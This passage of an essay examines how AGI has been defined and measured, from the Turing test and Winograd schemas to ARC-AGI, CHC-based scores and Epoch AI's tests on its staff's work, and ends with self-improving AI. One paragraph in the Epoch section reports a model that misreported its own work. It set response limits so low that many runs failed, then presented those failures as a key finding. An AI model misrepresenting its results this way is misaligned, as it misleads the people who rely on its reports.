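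Scientific American remarks that the achievement "barely made the news". Jones and Bergen describe the game as a test of "humanlikeness" rather than a direct test of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Turing had expected machines to struggle to seem clever enough, but by 2025 ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was human. The persona prompt accordingly told GPT-4.5 that it did not know much about the world and should not pretend to.

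### Chess and Winograd schemas

For decades people treated chess as a proxy for thinking, though no one person had proposed it as a test and there was no agreement on what winning would prove. According to Scientific American, chess "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion" after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The loss of interest was reasonable, since the machine could only play chess. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in the same year.

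In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with one that he expected to be trivial to score and hard to game. It uses Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" gets only half of them right. People score about 95 percent. Levesque reasoned that a machine would need common sense to do as well, such as knowledge about objects and containers in the trophy example.

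Two of the people who developed the challenge with Levesque later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports that the only formal competition took place in 2016 and the best of six entries scored 58 percent on a set of similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 Kocijan's system reached 72.5 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1 percent.

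Researchers then found several ways to score well without common sense. For 37 of the 273 sentences, simple word associations give the answer. For example, in a sentence about a tree falling on a roof, the thing to be repaired is probably the roof. When another group tightened the scoring and corrected for clues in the data and for leakage from training text, the scores of existing models fell significantly. Models that chose the right answer often failed to pick the right explanation for it. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas does not show common sense, let alone intelligence.

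### The coffee test

The coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Passing was supposed to show that AGI had been achieved, but researchers stopped treating such tasks as part of AGI before machines had mastered them.

Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Yann LeCun still criticizes current systems for their limitations in the physical world. At Davos in January 2026, he cited the absence of domestic robots as evidence that language models "don't really deal with the real world" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close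 human-level intelligence really is*).

Dropping physical tasks from the definition made AGI easier to reach. Convenience might explain this change, since the people who redefined the goal were also trying to reach it. Pride in human uniqueness cannot explain it, because someone who wanted to protect that uniqueness would have kept the physical tasks.

### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

Each puzzle in the first ARC-AGI test, which Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose sharply only in 2024. The best competition entry that year reached 53.5 percent by continuing to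 train the model during the test, and OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also made rapid progress.

The Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the grids but used rules with several steps. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives scores for the same systems on both tests. The score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 53 percent to 3 percent, and that of a leading entry from the 2024 competition fell from 56 percent to 2.5 percent. This is good evidence that a high score on the first test did not show a general ability to work out rules. However, the new puzzles were also harder for people, who took about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 on the first test.

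The second test lasted less than two years. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December four competition teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize, with a top score of 91.25. Competitors must run their systems offline on limited hardware, so the ability to pass the test was no longer confined to the largest companies. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry, built on an open model, that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, and attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices.

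The Foundation had already begun to suspect that developers were training on large numbers of similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with grids written as plain numbers, in a prompt that didn't mention ARC. The model's reasoning still used the colours that ARC assigns to the numbers, such as green for 3, which suggests that its training data included a lot of ARC material.

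*ARC-AGI-3* replaced the puzzles in March 2026 with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the system takes, squared, so a system that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline earns 1 percent. The best frontier model scored 0.5 percent at launch. The Foundation reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person might not be able to finish them all.

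The next dispute concerned the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness was lowering its models' scores. One of the two settings let a model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the other let it condense a long history. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's best scores as 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

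Headlines compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that an earlier OpenAI model had scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, still a very large jump. In the adapted harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The adapter is a general feature that any developer can use, so using it isn't coaching for these particular games. But it means that what counts as "passing" now depends on which conditions one thinks are fair, and ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores.

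In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that Astra also became the first model to score 100 percent, using a setup with an adapter. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and acknowledges that frontier models have generally matched people once they understand a game's mechanics.

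FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, lasted only slightly longer. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, at about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. FrontierMath was never a test of general intelligence, but it shows how much harder the tests given to AI had become, since anyone could be an interrogator in Turing's test but most people could not attempt a Tier 4 problem.

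| Test | Date | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% | *ARC-AGI-2* |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | Mowshowitz |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best frontier model | 0.5% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
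| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted | Mowshowitz |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | QbitAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (revised) | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | QbitAI |

Competition entries run on a separate, more closely guarded set of puzzles, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of the companies' models.

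ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It is now considering how its test series, created to measure progress towards AGI, could also test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

### Definitions that moved up, down and sideways

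As the tests changed, some definitions of AGI became more demanding. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. No single person meets that standard. Genewein and colleagues, writing for the company Hassabis runs, used a far lower standard, the abilities of the median human.

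Other definitions became less demanding, for example when researchers dropped physical tasks. OpenAI's economic definition is harder to rank. A system could do most paid work without ever producing a great scientific idea, and it would then be AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by Hassabis's. But an economic standard can also be stricter, because a brilliant system that made an unpredictable mistake every hour might be worth little to an employer.

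OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the definition of AGI financial consequences and required an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. Scientific American asked how the panel would decide. The panel never had to, because the companies changed the deal again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive, though it would still run through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says the AGI clause is gone.

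When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it declared that the AGI era had begun, according to TNW. A year earlier, such an announcement could have started a formal process with large sums at stake, but by September it could no longer do so.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the claim before OpenAI did, in an October 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* entitled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They argued that the language models of the day, despite their many flaws, could handle a wide range of topics and tasks, including ones their developers had not planned for. They expected later generations to recognise these models as the first examples of AGI, much as people now regard the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

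Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the case again in *Nature* in 2026. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, which is roughly what the Turing test requires. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They find that current models have reached the first two tiers, and argue that the third cannot be necessary for general intelligence because hardly any human has reached it.

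They answer several objections by asking whether the same fault would disqualify a person. They compare models' tendency to make things up with people's false memories, and they answer the objection that models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. These replies work against critics who treat a single fault as decisive. They are less effective against critics who think the faults reveal a shallow way of solving problems, because those critics are asking how far the abilities would extend to unfamiliar tasks.

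When Hassabis said "nowhere near" that January, he was using a higher standard. Kahn reports that he wanted AI to come up with its own breakthrough conjectures, which he called "much harder" than proving other people's. That ability belongs in the third tier. But Hassabis also listed more ordinary gaps, including learning continuously and learning from only a few examples, which nearly every adult can do. The four professors could reject his demand for breakthroughs, but they would still have to address these gaps.

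Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier. According to The Decoder, he now thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs. His remark is good evidence that at least one well-informed person changed his standard, but it doesn't show whether he had a good reason. In 2019 he may not have imagined that a system could do so much while learning so little from its own experience.

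### Pride or correction

Belkin, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, takes a view close to Hofstadter's. He says the subject is emotionally charged because it threatens the belief that humans are uniquely intelligent, and he compares the change with those brought about by Copernicus and Darwin. Pride may well influence some people, but an objection can be right whatever the motive for raising it, so motives don't settle whether the standard should have changed.

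A more useful check is whether anyone had written down the extra requirement before a machine passed the test. Critics who add a requirement afterwards may have chosen it because the machine fails it, which they could not have done years earlier. This check can be applied to the Turing test, Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI.

After GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, the main objection was that fooling people is not the same as being intelligent. This objection predates the result. Critics warned as early as 1964 that human judges were fallible, and in 2023, when GPT-4 was still doing worse than people, Jones and Bergen referred to the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence". But almost any objection to such a famous test would have a precedent, because by one count its commentators have made more than 800 separate claims and counter-arguments.

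Winograd schemas are a better case, because the early warnings were specific. In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Ernest Davis, one of the challenge's developers, to predict that people would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. The next year the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the developers whether a pass would convince them that a system was intelligent. In 2013, six years before any system came close to human scores, Charles Ortiz and others suggested that systems should have to explain their answers. When models came close, they often failed to do this. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that the critics "all turned out to be correct".

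When the developers changed their minds, they accepted an objection that other people had made years earlier rather than inventing a new one to avoid conceding. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) notes that requiring explanations makes the questions harder to write and, if the answers are free-form, harder to score. This helps to explain why a known weakness stayed in the test.

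ARC-AGI gives a mixed result:

- **From the first test to the second.** *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes each version as a response to limitations that progress on the previous one had revealed. On that account, the demand for longer chains of rules came after systems had begun to do well, and it fails the check.
- **From the second test to the third.** The Foundation ran a public preview of its interactive games in July 2025, two months after o3 had scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) then listed exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition as new requirements. All this came well before Astra's 95.8 percent, so it passes.
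- **After the third test.** ARC Prize wrote in September that it had made clear at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, dated April 2026, does call the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target", and it does describe "paradigm-shifting innovation" as out of reach. It does not list fixed rules and definite goals as a weakness of the games.

The check counts only specific requirements announced in advance, because a general warning that more tests will follow, such as "definitionally a moving target", would excuse any later requirement. An objection raised late can still be correct. For example, o3's drop from 53 percent to 3 percent was real, regardless of when the Foundation thought of testing for it.

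In these three cases, most of the movement looks like correction. But the evidence comes mainly from specialists who build and criticise tests, so we can infer little from it about everyone else. Even if each correction was reasonable, AGI remains hard to use as a milestone, because after seventy-five years there is still no test that its own designers would accept as sufficient. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models and a co-author of the Winograd history, called success on ARC-AGI impressive but "not —despite the name of the task—proof of AGI". ARC Prize agrees with him on that narrow point.

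Later events could test some of the requirements now on record. Hassabis has asked for original conjectures of great importance, and both he and Vinyals have asked for systems that keep learning from experience. If AI does these things and they still decline to call it general intelligence, the argument that motivated reasoning drives changes in the requirements will be much stronger than it is today.

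## What benchmark scores say about general intelligence

Most of the tests that machines have passed used a single kind of task. Psychologists give people many different tests, and several groups have tried to do the same with AI. These groups have to choose which abilities to test and how to combine dozens of results into an overall verdict. The second problem has caused at least as much trouble as the first.

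### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by factor analysis of about a century of test results. General intelligence is at the top, with broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), *A Definition of AGI* leaves out six physical or sensory ones and defines ten domains for machines from the rest.

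Each domain is worth ten points, divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, a system can earn four points for working out rules from examples, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
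| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but neither model could store new long-term memories, such as the ending of a draft novel a user had shown it the day before. Neither earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts). Hendrycks and colleagues observe that developers work around these weaknesses by giving a model a huge amount of text to reread in place of a memory, and a search tool to look up what it cannot reliably recall. These "capability contortions" can make a system look more general than it is.

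Hendrycks and colleagues define the score by describing tasks and giving examples, without a fixed set of questions. People grade a system by hand with the best tests available. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers, but two careful graders could reach different totals. Hand grading may also explain why later scores are hard to find. The project's official page gives figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the paper on human-AI coevolution, from November 2026, still relies on the original table. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. That year is over, and nobody seems to have scored the models released during it.

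The total also depends on how one divides up the abilities. The 16-ability version of CHC theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, so long-term memory accounts for 20 of the 100 points. If they had kept it as one of nine domains, GPT-5 would have scored 61 instead of 57. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but uses only five domains, scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1, and includes sensory and motor ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude.

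Another difficulty is that CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and a skill is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person, as Chollet argued about chess. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that would be very strange in a human adult.

### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google proposed a scale with no total score in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They rate performance separately from generality, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow, and they describe levels of autonomy separately as well. An "emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one at least the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one at least the 99th, and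 a "superhuman" one beats everyone. According to *AGI Defined*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, they considered the large multimodal models of the time "emerging AGI".

Applying these levels requires a set of tasks and a group of people to compare AI systems with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to supply both. Its ten "cognitive faculties" differ a good deal from the ten CHC domains. They include separate categories for attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), but not for mathematics or reading.

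In their procedure, evaluators first test a system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, an independent party should check them, and developers should not see them in advance. Evaluators then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

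This makes "human level" much more precise, but also stricter than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues describe one profile that is above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would have it. People's abilities are related, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one faculty. A system could therefore be as able as a typical adult overall without meeting this standard.

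The paper's profiles are of imaginary systems because many of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026 Google DeepMind launched a public competition to fill these gaps (Burnell and Kelly 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test a system with its built-in tools, since that is how people will use it. They concede that this is a bit like concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The argument over what software may be built around a model in ARC-AGI-3 would therefore recur for each of the ten faculties.

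### What one total can hide

Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is 900 ÷ 10 = 90. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores' product, so a single zero makes it 0.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they warn that a system with a score of 90 and no memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls their framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that it treats intelligence as a "flat checklist". He gives a similar example, in which a system with 90 percent in processing speed earns nine points towards general intelligence even if it can remember nothing new.

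Whether the arithmetic or geometric mean better predicts a system's usefulness depends on how many abilities each task needs. If each task needed one ability, and all ten came up equally often, the system with nine perfect scores and no memory could do 90 percent of tasks, which matches its arithmetic mean. If each task needed three abilities, picked at random, it could do 70 percent, and with five it could do half. If every task needed all ten, it could do none, which matches its geometric mean of zero.

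Translating a page or answering a factual question needs only a few abilities, so the arithmetic mean is a fair guide to how well a model can help with separate small tasks. A job that lasts for weeks needs nearly all of them, including the ability to remember last week's instructions, so the geometric mean should be the better predictor for whole jobs. Consistent with this, a reader commenting on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares GPT-5's AGI score of 57 with its results on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 real freelance jobs, of which it could complete only 1.7 percent.

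The geometric mean also has serious faults. It gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, zero, although GPT-5 did as well or better in every domain. It is also very sensitive near zero. If the forgetful system's memory score rose from 0 to 1, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 63, and the other 99 points of memory would add only 37. A small grading error could therefore change the score more than years of progress would. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that penalises uneven profiles, and the same reader reports that this kind of scoring gives GPT-5 about 24.

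An average is better for tracking progress than for deciding whether a system is AGI. For that decision, requiring a minimum score in every domain would be simpler than using either mean, and it would settle how to classify systems that are brilliant but uneven. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Under a minimum-score rule, a system with gaps large enough to be called "jagged" would not be AGI.

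### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. One way to check is to see whether scores predict performance outside the test. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, did this in autumn 2026 by giving AI models its own employees' work to do.

In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch marked the results against the criteria it applies to its staff, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

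Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average score of 65 percent. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' responses that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Astra may have done most of the experiment properly, but its conclusion would have misled anyone who relied on it.

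Epoch ran the test again in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

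The 17-point gap suggests that Epoch's work requires something that its index hardly measures. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at real work. Benchmark designers often want to distinguish new models from old ones, so they don't compare models with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. In the October round, models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to use judgement.

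Similar total scores can also hide different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index. Astra's lead was larger in mathematics, where it set a record, but it trailed by three points in software engineering. An employer who needs only one of these skills would learn little from the total.

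The test is weak evidence about which model is better at work in general. It has only 11 tasks, each attempted once, so scoring 0 instead of 90 on a single task would lower a model's average by about eight points. The result may also be specific to one small research organisation. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first.

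No model passed a single task, but Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models pass, the remaining tasks will always be ones they fail. The people setting the standard also understandably have a stake in whether AI can do their jobs.

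Mantell and Stewart report that models with freely downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Such models also generally score lower on benchmarks, so the test does not show that benchmarks are uninformative. The index seems to separate strong models from weak ones, but seems to be a poor guide to how the leading models rank and how much work they can do unaided.

### The case against AGI as a "north-star goal"

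Better measurement would not satisfy some critics. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to organising research around AGI at all. Their position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes six "traps" in choosing research goals. They believe talk of AGI makes these traps worse.

The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and assume they have the same goal. News stories and company marketing, for example, often mention AGI as if everyone agreed on what it was. "Supercharging bad science" happens when vague concepts make claims hard to test. One example is a paper that treated a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination".

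Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers fall into the trap of "presuming value-neutrality" when they present a choice about values as a technical matter. They cite work on universal intelligence, a measure that Legg and Hutter designed without reference to people, as an example. They also describe a "goal lottery", in which researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives even though it has too little merit. Their example is the race for top benchmark scores, which brings researchers money and prestige even when the scores are poor evidence of how well a system works in real use. They are wary of the ARC-AGI benchmark for this reason.

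"Generality debt" means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but they cannot specify those conditions for a system meant to learn and act in any environment. The last trap, "normalized exclusion", means leaving the people affected by AI, and experts from other fields, out of the choice of goals. The example is a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft to define AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that such a target leads to the most useful products, especially for minority groups.

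They recommend that researchers state highly specific goals, that the field pursue many goals by many routes, and that more communities and disciplines help choose those goals. In practice, pursuing many goals by many routes would mean spreading computing power more evenly among different kinds of research.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also respond to the argument that AGI only needs a better definition. They agree that Morris and colleagues reduced the illusion of consensus by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. But they argue that having a single unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the term AGI now encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it.

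The point about hype is stronger than the first point, which assumes that pluralism is right. Supporters of a single goal deny that. The paper gives examples of each trap but doesn't measure how much talk of AGI contributes to it. Researchers also chase benchmark scores in image recognition and translation, where AGI hardly comes up. And a coordinated field may achieve things that a scattered one cannot. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow for this in an emergency such as climate change, but they do not think AI research should start from that assumption.

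Replacing AGI with RSI would address only part of their argument. RSI is more specific because it concerns one kind of work, but it would still be a single goal, and a few companies with enormous computing resources and eager investors would be choosing it for everyone else.

### What a flawed benchmark is good for

When a benchmark's tasks are public, outsiders can repeat the test and find its mistakes, which they can't do with an expert's impression that a model "feels" intelligent. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. But publishing the tasks also lets developers train on them, which is why Burnell and colleagues prefer private tests with independent checks.

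Scores also make claims of AGI falsifiable, though a test can settle an argument only if someone runs it and both sides accept the result. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived, and Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". An agreed test would have given them something to check. Marcus had helped write one in *A Definition of AGI*, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes him for arguing from ten other requirements instead, some of which sound more like superintelligence.

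A flawed measure can still track progress if its error stays roughly constant. Bathroom scales that read three kilograms too high will still show that someone has lost five kilograms. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro at about 162 in April 2026, and that rise can be evidence of progress even if neither number measures how much work the models can do. But the comparison fails if developers train their models more heavily for the tests each year, because the error then grows with the score.

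Leaked questions, faulty answer keys, unclear testing conditions, a preference for tasks that are easy to grade, and pressure to chase scores can affect any benchmark, including one for AI research, so changing the target would not remove these problems. Epoch's test already covers some of the work involved in RSI, and Astra's mistake with the response limit was a mistake in AI research.

Other criticisms apply only to measures of general intelligence. Someone has to decide which abilities count, how much weight each one gets, and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For a particular job, people can settle these questions by checking the work. Epoch could look at the charts Fable 5.1 made for it and decide that the model could do the job, without needing a theory of intelligence. General intelligence has no comparable outcome to check, so the choice of weights remains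 a matter of opinion.

Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out the whole of AI research and development and create "markedly more advanced" systems without human input. They say it could come before or after AGI. An evaluator of recursive self-improvement could ignore how the system did the research and look only at whether its successor was better. But unless "better" means something narrow, such as lower running costs, the evaluator would need a measure of general ability to compare the two systems.

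## What mathematical models say about self-improving AI

Theorists have used logic to study programs that rewrite their own code, and the economics of growth to study companies that use AI to automate their research. A program that rewrites itself has to judge whether each new version would be better. For a company automating its research, the main question is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

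### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. It works roughly as follows:

1. The designer gives the machine a utility function, a formula that scores how well it does over its remaining lifetime.
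2. The designer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the machine's own starting program.
3. While the machine works on its ordinary task, one part of the program, the proof searcher, goes through possible proofs one by one.
4. The searcher looks for a proof that switching now to some particular new program would bring higher expected utility than keeping the old program and searching further.
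5. If it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program may differ in any respect, and may even have a different proof searcher.

The Gödel machine compares each possible rewrite with keeping its old program, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. It therefore will not accept a small gain that would prevent a larger one. Schmidhuber called its rewrites globally optimal for this reason. But this guarantee holds only if the machine's axioms describe its environment correctly. If they misdescribe it, the machine can prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

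The need for proof has kept the Gödel machine theoretical. To choose between two settings for a neural network, an engineer would try both on a sample and keep the better one, but a Gödel machine would have to prove from its axioms that switching to the new setting raises expected utility over its remaining lifetime. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large neural network operating in the real world. Searching blindly for one is hopeless, since there are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits and a useful proof would be far longer. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms, so the machine would miss some real improvements. People who build self-modifying systems therefore test changes instead of proving them, which means they have no guarantee that a change is an improvement.

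### Can a system certify that it is general?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, asks whether a system could establish that it has reached AGI. The paper defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, how often each task occurs, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. Under this definition, whether a program is AGI depends only on its behavior, not its code. Majumdar concludes that no computable procedure can approve all the systems that meet this definition and no others. This includes any procedure that a system runs on itself.

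A simplified example shows why no program can always tell whether an agent can do every task on an endless list. Take any program P and an agent that can do every task on the list, and alter the agent so that, before attempting the *n*th task, it runs P for *n* steps and gives up if P has finished. The altered agent can do the whole list only if P never finishes. A checker that was always right about such agents would therefore also reveal whether any given program ever finishes, which Turing proved that no program can do in general.

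The result rules out only one kind of self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly rewrites itself and relies on a perfect internal test to confirm that each version is still an AGI. A checker can still certify some systems and leave the rest undecided, and if the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, a tester can run the system on all of them. A Gödel machine doesn't need to determine whether it is an AGI, and a company can adopt a successor because it does better in trials. The limit applies to outside auditors as well as to systems that examine themselves.

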